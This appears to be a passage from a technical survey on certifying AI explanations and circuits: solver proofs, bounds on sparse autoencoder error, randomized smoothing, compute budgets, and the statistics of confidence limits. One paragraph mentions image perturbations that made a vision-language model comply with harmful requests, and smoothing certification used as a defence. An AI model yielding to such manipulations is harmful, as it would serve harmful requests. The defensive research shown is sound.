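| GPT-2 Small, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B | 124 million to 2.6 billion | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Bounded error within a region, one layer at a time | Ladner and Althoff |

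*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also certifies concept rankings in five language models, but only against errors from an approximation.

Current models are far larger. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* discusses the cost of explaining a model with a trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as Gemma 2 2B and 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 Small.

For larger models, researchers have measured stability without certifying it. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compares the sets of important tokens before and after a small change to the prompt. Over only ten prompts per model, the average overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Wang and Jia also computed their word scores for the chatbot Vicuna-7B, but reported certified results only for BERT-based text classifiers.

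### Proving that a circuit matches the network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a solver to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. They join the full network to a copy in which every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero, and give both the same input. The solver then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

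Suppose a network adds the outputs of two units, relu(x) and relu(x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first. At x = 0.9 the second unit outputs zero, so the circuit and the network agree. At x = 1.1 they differ by 0.1. The circuit would pass a test at 0.9, but with a tolerance of δ = 0.05 no solver can certify it for the region from 0.7 to 1.1.

Setting the removed components to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since the network may never produce those values. A second guarantee, patching robustness, keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the removed components take any values the full network gives them somewhere in the region. In the example, the second unit can then output anything from 0 to 0.1, so the circuit's output at x = 0.9 can be off by 0.1.

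#### Finding a small circuit

The whole network agrees with itself, so the circuit also has to be small. The main algorithm starts with all components and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver can still prove agreement. One pass takes one solver query per component. Repeating passes until no single removal succeeds can take a number of queries proportional to the square of the number of components.

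Even when no single component can be removed without changing the output, removing two together might leave it unchanged. For example, if one component adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing either changes the output, but removing both does not. A binary search is faster, with a logarithmic number of queries, but it guarantees only that at least one component of the circuit is necessary.

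A single pass provably avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This holds when the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the region for the removed components includes the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is strong, and the example does not meet it, because the first unit can output 0.7 and the second 0.1, but no single x produces both.

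Even if nothing can be removed from a circuit, a smaller valid one may exist. Blocking sets give a lower limit on the size. Each is a group of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one, so a valid circuit can't be smaller than the smallest selection that includes a component from every blocking set. If the solver proves that this selection is itself a valid circuit, no smaller one exists. In some runs, the one-pass algorithm found a circuit whose size equaled the lower limit.

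#### Results and running times

The experiments used 100 circuits for each of four small image networks. The comparison circuits came from the same algorithm, with a test on sampled inputs instead of the proof.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit | Time with patching robustness instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
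| MNIST digits | 19% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 47% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 10% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, although they had passed their own tests. The proved circuits had only one to three more components on average. But each sampled circuit took less than a second, and the proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

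*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this kind of work is still limited to small models because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, so a single pass with one query per connection would take nearly four days at ten seconds per query. The queries would also be much harder, since interval bounds loosen quickly in transformers. The binary search would need only about 15 queries, but it gives a weak guarantee.

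### A verified circuit in a rebuilt GPT-2

Somani instead changed the model until the proof became easy. In the main task, the model is given text with an open quotation mark and has to choose between a single and a double closing mark. In a related task, it chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket.

For each circuit, Somani tries to verify four properties:

- Equivalence: on every prompt in a fixed list, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
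- Invariance: prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice.
- Edge necessity: for every connection in the circuit, setting it to zero changes the choice on at least one prompt.
- Robustness: the choice stays the same if every entry of the circuit's final internal state moves by up to ε.

In a toy transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task, the solver verified all four properties directly. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six. Direct verification was intractable at the size of GPT-2 Small, partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

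#### Making the model easier to verify

Somani first trained a version of GPT-2 with simpler operations, replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative, and the curved activation function with LeakyReLU. These two changes raised the loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.197.

The next step was to remove layer normalization, which involves a square root and a division. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani replaced all 25 normalization layers with fixed scaling, then merged the scaling into the neighbouring weights. This added only 0.0087 to the loss, out of a total increase of 0.072 over the ordinary model. Most of the increase came from sparsemax.

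Somani then searched this model for small circuits and tested them on new prompts. In the first two rounds, the bracket circuits completed 247 and 255 of 256 new prompts correctly. In the third round, the bracket circuit completed all 512 correctly, but it used all 144 attention heads and 340 connections. The quotation circuit from that round had 17 connections and missed one prompt. Both tasks require the same simple procedure, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference probably reflects how this particular model distributes the computation.

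#### Replacing attention with a program

Somani therefore built an exact quotation circuit instead of searching for one, replacing the attention patterns of two heads with short programs. Each program picks out earlier tokens by their identity and position, without multiplying queries and keys.

Retraining the whole model restored its accuracy, but the model could then do the task without the programs. Somani found that a backup route existed before the replacement, because the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with the two original heads removed. So Somani froze all the other weights and trained only those that carry information through the programs. This training can't create a new route around the programs, because its effects disappear when the programs are removed.

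The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately), from there to one program head, and from that head to the output. For a given prompt, the program's selection is fixed and the sign of every LeakyReLU input is known, so the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions. Verifying all four properties on 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding took 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, so building it for all 1,280 would have taken about a week.

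The robustness calculation is the same as for a linear probe when every entry can change by up to ε. If the correct mark leads by m, and the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights add up to W, the radius is m/W. For example, a lead of 3 with W = 200 gives a radius of 0.015. The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226.

#### What the proof covers

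The radius applies to the circuit's final internal state, so it doesn't cover rewordings of the prompt. Checking equivalence on the 1,280 listed prompts doesn't require a solver, since one can run the circuit on each of them, as Somani acknowledges. The circuit was built and verified on the same prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

The proof also applies only to the rebuilt model, which has a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 25.6, compared with 23.0 for the ordinary version. The verified circuit closes quotations correctly, but even the rebuilt model hardly depends on it, because the backup route gets 98% of the prompts right without either program.

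A solver is more useful when the listed examples don't cover every case. In another experiment, Somani trained a small network to imitate a quotation circuit and used a solver to compare the network with a proposed program. The program had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a short sequence of punctuation marks on which the program gave the wrong answer.

Extending the list to all possible prompts isn't feasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) suggests converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that computer scientists know how to analyse. The theory covers a one-layer transformer. The conversion also needs the model's output for every pairing of a prefix and a suffix up to a chosen length. With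 GPT-2's vocabulary, a maximum length of two tokens already requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

### Bounds for single layers of unmodified models

Ladner and Althoff leave the language model as it is and verify one layer at a time. They study sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations, and transcoders, which imitate the output of an MLP layer. People treat the features of these networks as features of the language model, so errors in approximating the layer can make the features misleading.

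The researchers collect a layer's activations on reworded versions of each sentence and enclose them in a region. A solver then finds an upper limit on the largest difference between the imitation and the original in any single entry, and an attack provides a lower limit.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven error of the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the activations themselves. The proven error was larger in later layers, but the lower limits on the error rose too, so loose bounds can't be the only cause of the increase. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to keep the solver's bound small, the proven error fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also used 81% fewer active features, about 14 per token on average.

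The guarantee for the features themselves was much weaker. Only two or three of the 20 most active features provably remained after rewording. A better solver could raise this number only to a limited extent, because even replacing a single word with a synonym changed which features were most active. For GPT-2's original autoencoders, the top-20 sets before and after the replacement overlapped by 0.37 on average across the layers, or about 11 shared features. For the transcoders, the overlap was 0.79. Some of the instability comes from the language model, since these one-word replacements changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

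These proofs don't yet connect the input to the features. The region at each layer comes from a sample of reworded sentences, so another rewording could produce activations outside it. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block of the model in turn and check that its possible outputs fit inside the next block's region. The regions are currently too small for this, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

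### A sampling budget for a 70-billion-parameter model

Sampling avoids loose bounds because it only requires running the model many times. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and calculating the gradient with respect to the input takes about two more. For 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, one forward and gradient pass therefore takes

4 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 2,000 = 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

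One H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so this takes 1.4 seconds. A forward pass alone takes 0.7 seconds. The times below are for this model and prompt, using the sample sizes of several methods.

| Calculation | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stability rate, 150 samples | 150 forward | 1.8 minutes |
| Gradient map, 1,000 samples | 1,000 with gradient | 23 minutes |
| Certified detection of changed words, 10,000 samples | 10,000 forward | 1.9 hours |
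| Sparsified SmoothGrad, 8,192 samples | 8,192 with gradient | 3.2 hours |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps for each of 1,000 samples | 50,000 with gradient | 19 hours |
| Gradient map, 100,000 samples | 100,000 with gradient | 39 hours |
| RISE, 6,000 masks for each of 100 samples | 600,000 forward | 4.9 days |

The samples don't depend on one another, so 100 chips could finish the 39-hour calculation in 23 minutes with the same total chip time. Certifying a circuit by vote should take little computation beyond that needed to find it, if the algorithm can reuse its stored scores.

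For a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token, each gradient pass would take 20 seconds, so 1,000 samples would take 5.6 hours and 100,000 would take 23 days. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls integrated gradients computationally prohibitive at this size. A single map with 50 steps would take only about 17 minutes of chip time, but 1,000 noisy copies would take nearly 12 days. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation.

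A long prompt makes each pass slower but hardly increases the number of samples needed. Suppose we want to certify which tokens are in the top tenth of the map on more than 75% of all noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence for all 2,000 tokens together. A token must then be in the top tenth on about 82% of the sampled copies if we draw 1,000 samples, or 95% if we draw 100. So 1,000 samples, which take 23 minutes, should be enough for a useful map if the rankings are fairly consistent across copies.

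### Certifying the outputs of large models with fewer samples

Research on smoothing large models has mostly tried to reduce the number of samples. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) points out that users can create a new image classifier by writing a prompt. Each classifier needs its own certificate, and ordinary certification can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

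Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certified answers from LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes an image and a text prompt. Earlier attacks had altered images to make such models comply with harmful requests. The researchers add noise to copies of the image, generate an answer for each copy, and use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. They certify that the majority verdict stays the same for every change to the image within a given radius.

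They also estimate how much of the radius survives with fewer samples. If typical inputs get the same verdict on at least 70% of noisy copies, the average radius with n samples is about

1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius with unlimited samples. Here z depends on the permitted error and is 3.29 for an error of 0.001. The formula gives 46% of the full radius for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. In the experiments, 100 samples gave about half the radius of 10,000 samples. On four A100 chips, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000.

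Seferis and colleagues argue that the certificate remains valid as long as the judge's error rate is below one half. Their argument assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose it labels 5% of harmful answers as harmless but makes no other mistakes. If 52% of answers get the label "harmless", only 49.5% are harmless, so the majority label is wrong. The certificate still holds for the majority label the judge assigns, since the model and the judge can be treated as a single classifier.

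*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to GPT-3.5. The method replaces random words with synonyms, discards samples whose meaning differs from the main group, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. The paper reports average radii of 1.6 changed words for film reviews, 3.5 for news articles and 1.2 for mathematics problems. Using a list of synonyms made the method nearly seven times as fast as asking a language model to fill in hidden words.

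However, these radii don't follow from the proof, which counts the samples that keep a changed word and assumes that the change doesn't affect the others. That assumption holds if a mask hides the word completely, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the replacements will be synonyms of "polite", so the attack can influence every sample. Plain masking doesn't have this flaw. In the same tests it gave average radii of 1.2, 2.8 and 0.8 words, although these count changes to a version of the text that a language model had already shortened.

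All these certificates cover a verdict or an answer, not an explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proves that two models can make identical predictions on all the data used for certification but have different gradients. The construction gives one model a large weight on a feature that is always zero in those data. Noise could make the feature nonzero and expose the difference, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to smoothing. Still, the attacks on saliency maps showed that an explanation can change while the answer stays the same.

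The savings in samples carry over to explanations, because the same statistics apply to any yes-or-no vote, such as whether a token is in the top tenth of a map. But gradient maps require access to the weights, so outsiders can't certify them for closed models. Methods that only hide words and compare the answers would still work.

### Is computing time the main barrier?

Computing time and loose bounds are serious barriers for solver proofs, but the computation needed for sampling seems manageable. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 samples for each of 2,000 texts in each of three datasets, or two million samples per dataset. Anyone with similar computing resources could certify many explanations.

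The bigger problem is probably how models and attribution methods behave on altered text. With random masking, the certified radius can't exceed 1/(2λ) tokens, regardless of computing power, where λ is the share of samples in which each token is visible. To cover changes to 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, λ can be at most 0.025, which leaves 50 tokens visible per sample.

The effect of masking depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna on unattacked text, its accuracy with plain masking was 84% on film reviews and 82% on news articles. With their synonyms, it was 91% and 84%. A topic or an opinion often remains recognisable when many words are missing, but a question about a contract may not. If each word stays visible with probability 0.2, a 20-word question stays fully visible in about one in 10¹⁴ samples. Masking only the contract would avoid this, but then the certificate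 wouldn't cover changes to the question.

Wang and Jia faced the same problem, so they fine-tuned BERT on masked text to classify inputs with 80% of the words hidden. Hiding more words improved the certified detection of changed words, but at 90% the explanations became less faithful. For Vicuna, which they did not fine-tune, they hid only 40%. Each word was then visible in 60% of the samples, so changing one word could overturn the majority vote even if it was unanimous.

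Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on masked text might help, but the explanations would then describe the fine-tuned model. Hiding whole paragraphs instead of single words would make the remaining text easier to read, but the explanation could then show only which paragraphs matter, not which words. With 20 paragraphs and λ = 0.25, each sample contains about five complete paragraphs, and no change to a single paragraph can reverse a sufficiently clear vote.

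## What a guarantee costs in detail and in faithfulness

A method that returns the same map for every image has an unlimited certified radius, but the map contains no information about the image or the model. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019), Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues define an explanation's sensitivity as its largest change within a given distance of the input, and note that a constant explanation minimises it. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), Lin, Covert and Lee make the same point about methods that hide features and combine the resulting predictions, which would be perfectly stable if they multiplied every prediction by zero. Similarly, in tests by Anani and colleagues, some of the most certifiable maps located objects no better than chance.

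Smoothing moves any method towards giving the same explanation for every input, because it replaces each explanation with an average over a neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods of close inputs overlap. For Gaussian noise, one can calculate how much detail this removes.

### The limit on detail

As with smoothed saliency maps and concept scores, if two inputs are a distance d apart, applying Φ⁻¹ to their averaged 0-to-1 scores gives two numbers that differ by at most d/σ. The function Φ is steepest at zero, so the scores themselves differ most when these numbers are −d/2σ and d/2σ. The largest possible difference is therefore

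Φ(d/2σ) − Φ(−d/2σ) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

With a distance of d = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, d/(2σ) is 0.2 and Φ(0.2) is 0.579, so the limit is about 0.16. With the same σ, it rises to 0.38 at d = 0.25, 0.68 at d = 0.5 and 0.95 at d = 1.0. For small d, the limit is about 0.4d/σ.

This matters when a small change to the input alters what the model relies on. Suppose a classifier relies on the lungs in an X-ray unless a faint scanner tag appears in the corner, and then relies on the tag instead. The tag covers 100 pixels and brightens each by 0.01, so its ℓ2 length is 0.1. An accurate base method gives the tag's pixels a score of 0 without the tag and 1 with it. After smoothing, the two scores can differ by at most 0.16, for example 0.42 and 0.58. The maps look similar, although the model has switched from the lungs to the tag. A tag ten times as bright would have a length of 1.0, and the smoothed scores could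 then differ by almost as much as the original ones.

Whether this loss matters depends on what the map is for. A map that ignores faint changes is useful if those changes are accidental, but someone investigating why a faint change flipped the label needs the difference that smoothing removes. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) suggests that debugging a misclassification calls for fidelity to the model, while discovering general patterns in the data calls for stability.

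Certified pixel labels lose detail as the certified radius R grows. If a pixel is certified as "important" in one image and "not important" in another, the two images must be at least 2R apart. Doubling R therefore doubles this minimum distance.

Random masks similarly limit detail in text. If each word is visible in a quarter of the masks, even replacing "loved" with "hated" changes a score by at most 0.25.

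### Labels, patches and grey areas

Certified maps often lose detail in other ways. A map that marks the top tenth of a 224 × 224 image gives about 5,000 pixels the same label, whether a few of them dominate the prediction or all matter equally. Grouping pixels into a 14 × 14 grid makes each patch 16 pixels wide, so a scanner tag 10 pixels wide can fit inside one patch. The map then can't distinguish the tag from the tissue beside it.

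Abstention can hide important features when a model has two interchangeable ones. Suppose the X-ray has tags in two corners, and the model relies on whichever is clearer in each noisy copy. Each tag gets about half the votes, so with a threshold of 75% the method abstains on both, although the model always relies on one. An analyst could instead certify the statement "at least one of these two regions is in the top tenth", which would get every vote, but they would first have to suspect that the two regions belong together.

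### Which model does the explanation describe?

Smoothing raises three separate questions about faithfulness:

- Does the smoothed explanation match the smoothed model?
- Does it match the model that people actually use?
- Could people use the smoothed model instead?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that averaging a score's gradient over Gaussian noise gives exactly the gradient of the smoothed model, whose score is the original score averaged over the same noise.

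The small network f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, so its gradient is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. At x = 0.1 with σ = 0.25, about 66% of noisy copies are positive and 34% are negative, so the averaged gradient is about 0.31. The averaged score, whose graph is a V with a rounded tip, has the same slope at 0.1. The averaged gradient therefore explains the averaged score accurately, but it is less than a third of the original network's slope, which is 1 at that point.

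This result applies to an averaged score, not to the majority vote that Cohen and colleagues certify. Each vote is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Averaging those zeros would give a blank map, even though the share of votes changes with the image.

The result also doesn't cover certified maps that count how often a pixel reaches the top tenth. Suppose pixel A has a gradient of 10 on a tenth of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, while pixel B always has a gradient of 0.5, which is enough to reach the top tenth. Averaging the gradients ranks A above B (1.0 against 0.5), but counting how often each pixel reaches the top tenth ranks B above A (100% against 10%). The two-label maps that Levine and colleagues certify use such counts, so they don't match the gradient of the averaged score.

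#### The gap to the deployed model

Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same image. Smoothing made the maps more alike but also made them differ more from the plain gradients. This stability is to changes in the training data, and Ye and Farnia note that it doesn't imply robustness to attacks on the input.

They also prove that the distance between the averaged and plain gradients is at most proportional to σ. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that smoothing makes a map less faithful. For a linear model, the two maps are identical at any noise level. The bound requires a smooth activation function. In the example of |x|, which isn't smooth at zero, the plain gradient just to the right of zero is 1 and the averaged gradient is almost 0, however small σ is.

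Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grainy look of plain gradient maps is not noise, because it reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail. They measure a map's graininess by its average spatial frequency, and use the change in this average as a proxy for the gap between a processed map and the plain gradient. These are the changes for two methods, averaged over 1,000 images:

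| Network | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network with ReLUs | 27% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 49% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | under 1% | 18% |

The proxy can miss differences, since two equally grainy maps can highlight different places. The small change for the transformer therefore doesn't show that its smoothed maps are faithful.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained the convolutional network with a rounded version of the ReLU. The average frequency of its plain gradient maps was 48% lower. There is no gap, because these maps are the network's own gradients. As with the gradient penalty of Wicker and colleagues, the explanation becomes simpler because the model has changed.

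#### Using the smoothed model instead

Deploying the smoothed model also closes the gap, provided that the deployed output is the averaged score that the gradients describe. This takes more computing time and often lowers accuracy, and it isn't always possible. If a bank has already used the original model to refuse a loan, an explanation of a smoothed model doesn't explain the refusal. An outside auditor usually can't replace the model being audited.

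For circuits, voting produces no smoothed model to deploy, so the voted circuit still has to match the original network.

### Does stability make explanations more faithful?

Some researchers argue that stability removes noise and so makes explanations more faithful. Others argue that it hides the model's real sensitivity. Much of the disagreement is about what size of change an explanation should account for.

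Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by changing the input and using the attribution to predict how the output will change. If I is the change and φ the attribution, the prediction is I·φ. Infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction over random changes.

In the example of |x| at x = 0.1, suppose the input moves by 1 in either direction with equal probability. The plain gradient has an infidelity of 1.62 and the averaged gradient 0.85, so smoothing helps. If the input moves by only 0.05, the plain gradient predicts the output exactly and the averaged one doesn't. These results are consistent because the plain gradient describes the slope at one point, while the averaged gradient also reflects the slope on the other side of zero.

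For the large moves, however, a blank explanation has an infidelity of 0.82, slightly better than the averaged gradient's. Smoothing can therefore lower infidelity just by shrinking a misleading score towards zero.

Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient on handwritten digits lowered sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they removed square patches and multiplied the gradient by the image, sensitivity halved but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. They also prove that smoothing lowers infidelity if the explanation varies much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, and if the explanation's errors partly cancel out. The theorem needs a stricter condition than the printed one, because its bound contains the factor 1 − 2√C₁, which is negative once C₁ exceeds 0.25, and the printed condition allows values up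 to 0.71.

A small study with 16 people suggests that lower infidelity doesn't always make a map more useful. Each picture had an animal in one half and a caption in the other, and the participants used the maps to guess which half the model relied on. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the participants' accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, which is chance. Their accuracy was 88% with an attribution designed to minimise infidelity.

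Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, judge a gradient by whether it points straight at the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. They show that smoothing a one-layer ReLU network makes the gradient at an input more similar to the gradient at its nearest boundary. On ImageNet, they measured a difference between these two gradients of 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Two gradients of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the gradients were evidently not all of length 1, and smaller gradients in the adversarially trained network may explain part of the improvement.

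*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that some findings should then hold across different methods. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they all use smoothing, because they all lose the same faint changes.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that smoothing a non-robust model gives strictly more robust explanations. They also prove that SmoothGrad's explanations, which are averaged gradients, can become less faithful as they become more robust, and support this with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network. The proof does not show that every increase in noise makes an explanation less faithful, so it is compatible with the gains that Yeh's group found from modest smoothing.

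There is less evidence for language models. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which includes tests on text, reports that its stabilising method slightly lowered some explanations' scores on the usual measures of faithfulness but raised the scores on "robust" versions that the paper introduces. Wang and Jia found the loss of faithfulness under heavier masking in BERT. Neither result covers a large model that generates text.

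### When a smoothed explanation also fits the original model

Lin and colleagues prove two bounds for removal-based attributions, such as occlusion, RISE and SHAP, and both can apply to smoothed models.

One bound covers changes to the input. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance the input moves, an attribution for n features changes by at most 2L√n per unit, or half that for RISE. The factor of 2 is there because each score is an average of differences between two predictions, both of which can change. The √n comes from combining the changes in n scores into a single distance.

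Gaussian smoothing guarantees that any class probability has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 0.4/σ, which is 1.6 at σ = 0.25. Moving the input by 0.1 can therefore change each prediction by at most 0.16 and each SHAP score by at most 0.32.

The bound assumes that fixed values or random samples from the data replace the hidden features. Some researchers prefer replacements that fit the visible features, because they find the resulting scores more informative. But changing the visible features then also changes the replacements, which loosens the bound.

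The other bound covers changes to the model, including the difference between the smoothed and deployed models. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, no SHAP score can differ by more than 2ε. For example, if the two models' probabilities are within 0.05 of each other on every partly hidden image that SHAP uses, their SHAP scores are within 0.1 of each other. This guarantees that the smoothed model's scores are faithful to the deployed model within that margin, although sampling can only estimate the largest difference in probability.

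Gradients have no such guarantee. In the example of |x|, reducing σ brings the averaged score arbitrarily close to the original, but their slopes still differ by nearly 1 just to the right of zero.

Lin and colleagues also show that the factor 2√n is the same for every method that keeps each feature's score between its smallest and largest contribution. Among these methods, only a change to the model can improve the bound. Tan and Tian similarly conclude that a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". Their conclusion is more convincing for removal-based methods than for gradient maps, which need a slowly changing gradient as well as a stable output to be robust.

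### Stable scores that don't answer the question

A score can be stable and correctly calculated but still fail to show what the user wants to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on a reference set. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

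Suppose two models each have a single feature x, and we compare x = 1 with the reference point x = 0. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.7, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 for x in both models. But if these trends continue past x = 1, increasing x slightly would raise A's output and lower B's, so a user can't work out from the score alone which way to change x to raise the output.

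The theorem extends this to many features. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, and the reference set includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, no test based on a feature's score can reliably predict, better than guessing, how the model responds to small changes in that feature. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave more simply, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

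The theorem doesn't cover SmoothGrad, whose scores aren't complete. Strictly, it doesn't cover SHAP on a Gaussian-smoothed model either, because the proof uses models with sharp corners and smoothing rounds those corners. But the problem remains if the noise is small compared with the width of B's rise and fall. A certificate that the score stays between 0.45 and 0.55 still wouldn't show whether increasing x raises the output.

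Another result does apply to averaged gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change continuously with the input can fail to show how to change a decision. The failures occur near a decision boundary, where the right direction in which to change the input switches. Gaussian averaging makes attributions continuous, so they can't jump from one direction to the other.

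Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. They test, for example, whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of such cases with no false alarms, and smoothing certificates require a similar number. The test needs a known limit on how fast the output can change, and ordinary networks rarely have a useful one. Gaussian smoothing provides one, but each run of the smoothed model takes many runs of the original.

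## Checking a reported certificate

Suppose a vendor sells a classifier that flags risky contracts and maps the tokens that mattered to each decision. For a contract of 2,000 tokens, the vendor reports "87% of tokens certified at radius 2, confidence 99.9%". The method behind this hypothetical report combines techniques that researchers already use.

The software makes 10,000 copies of the contract. In each copy, it keeps each token with probability 0.1 and masks the rest. An attribution method ranks the visible tokens and labels the top tenth "important" and the others "not important". Each token gets about 1,000 votes, one from every copy in which it is visible. Wang and Jia count in a similar way, so that a word doesn't score higher just because it appeared in more samples.

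Radius 2 means that a token keeps its label no matter which two other tokens someone replaces. Of the copies in which the token is visible, 0.9² = 81% hide both replaced tokens, so they stay the same. The vote share can therefore change by at most 0.19, and a share above 0.69 remains a majority. To certify a token, the vendor has to show that the token's true share, over all possible masks, exceeds 0.69.

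### Confidence limits

The vendor observes only about 1,000 votes per token, so it needs a lower confidence limit for the true share. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit is the true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) recommends this limit and calls the usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, unsound. The Wald interval estimates the error from p(1 − p), where p is the observed share. If all the votes agree, the estimated error is zero, so even ten identical votes would give a lower limit of 100%.

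The next check is whether the 99.9% confidence applies to each label or to all 2,000 together. If the vendor tests each token at α = 0.001, up to two labels could be false on average. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of labels, so that the confidence applies to all of them together.

The correction matters more for an image. Take a map of 50,176 pixels with 100 noisy copies and α = 0.001. Without a correction, a unanimous vote supports a share of 0.933. With the correction, it supports only

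(0.001 / 50,176)^(1/100) ≈ 0.84.

A unanimous vote of 100 copies passes a threshold of 0.75 but fails one of 0.95, however stable the map is. A threshold of 0.95 needs at least 346 copies, all in agreement, so if a report shows certified pixels at 0.95 with 100 copies, its statistics are wrong. At 0.75, a pixel needs 96 of the 100 votes, compared with 89 without the correction. Hoeffding's inequality is also valid here, but it is much looser. Its limit for a unanimous vote is 0.70, so no pixel could be certified at 0.75.

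With 1,000 votes per token, the correction costs the vendor very little. It raises the number of votes needed from about 736 to 761.

Fischer and colleagues offer two corrections, Bonferroni and Holm. Holm's method sorts the tests from strongest to weakest evidence and divides α by the number of tests remaining, so the limit loosens for later tests. In the image example, it would accept pixels with 95 votes only after about 83% of the pixels had passed with 96 or more. They also describe a weaker guarantee that allows a few false labels. If up to nine false labels are acceptable, 95 votes are enough from the start.

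Anani and colleagues use this sampling procedure for pixels, and *Certified Circuits* uses it with the Bonferroni correction. For the 3,840 channels of ResNet-101 and a threshold of 0.9, the correction raises the minimum number of samples from 66 to 144, well below the 1,000 that *Certified Circuits* draws. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) also corrects for multiple tests, using the Bonferroni or Holm method.

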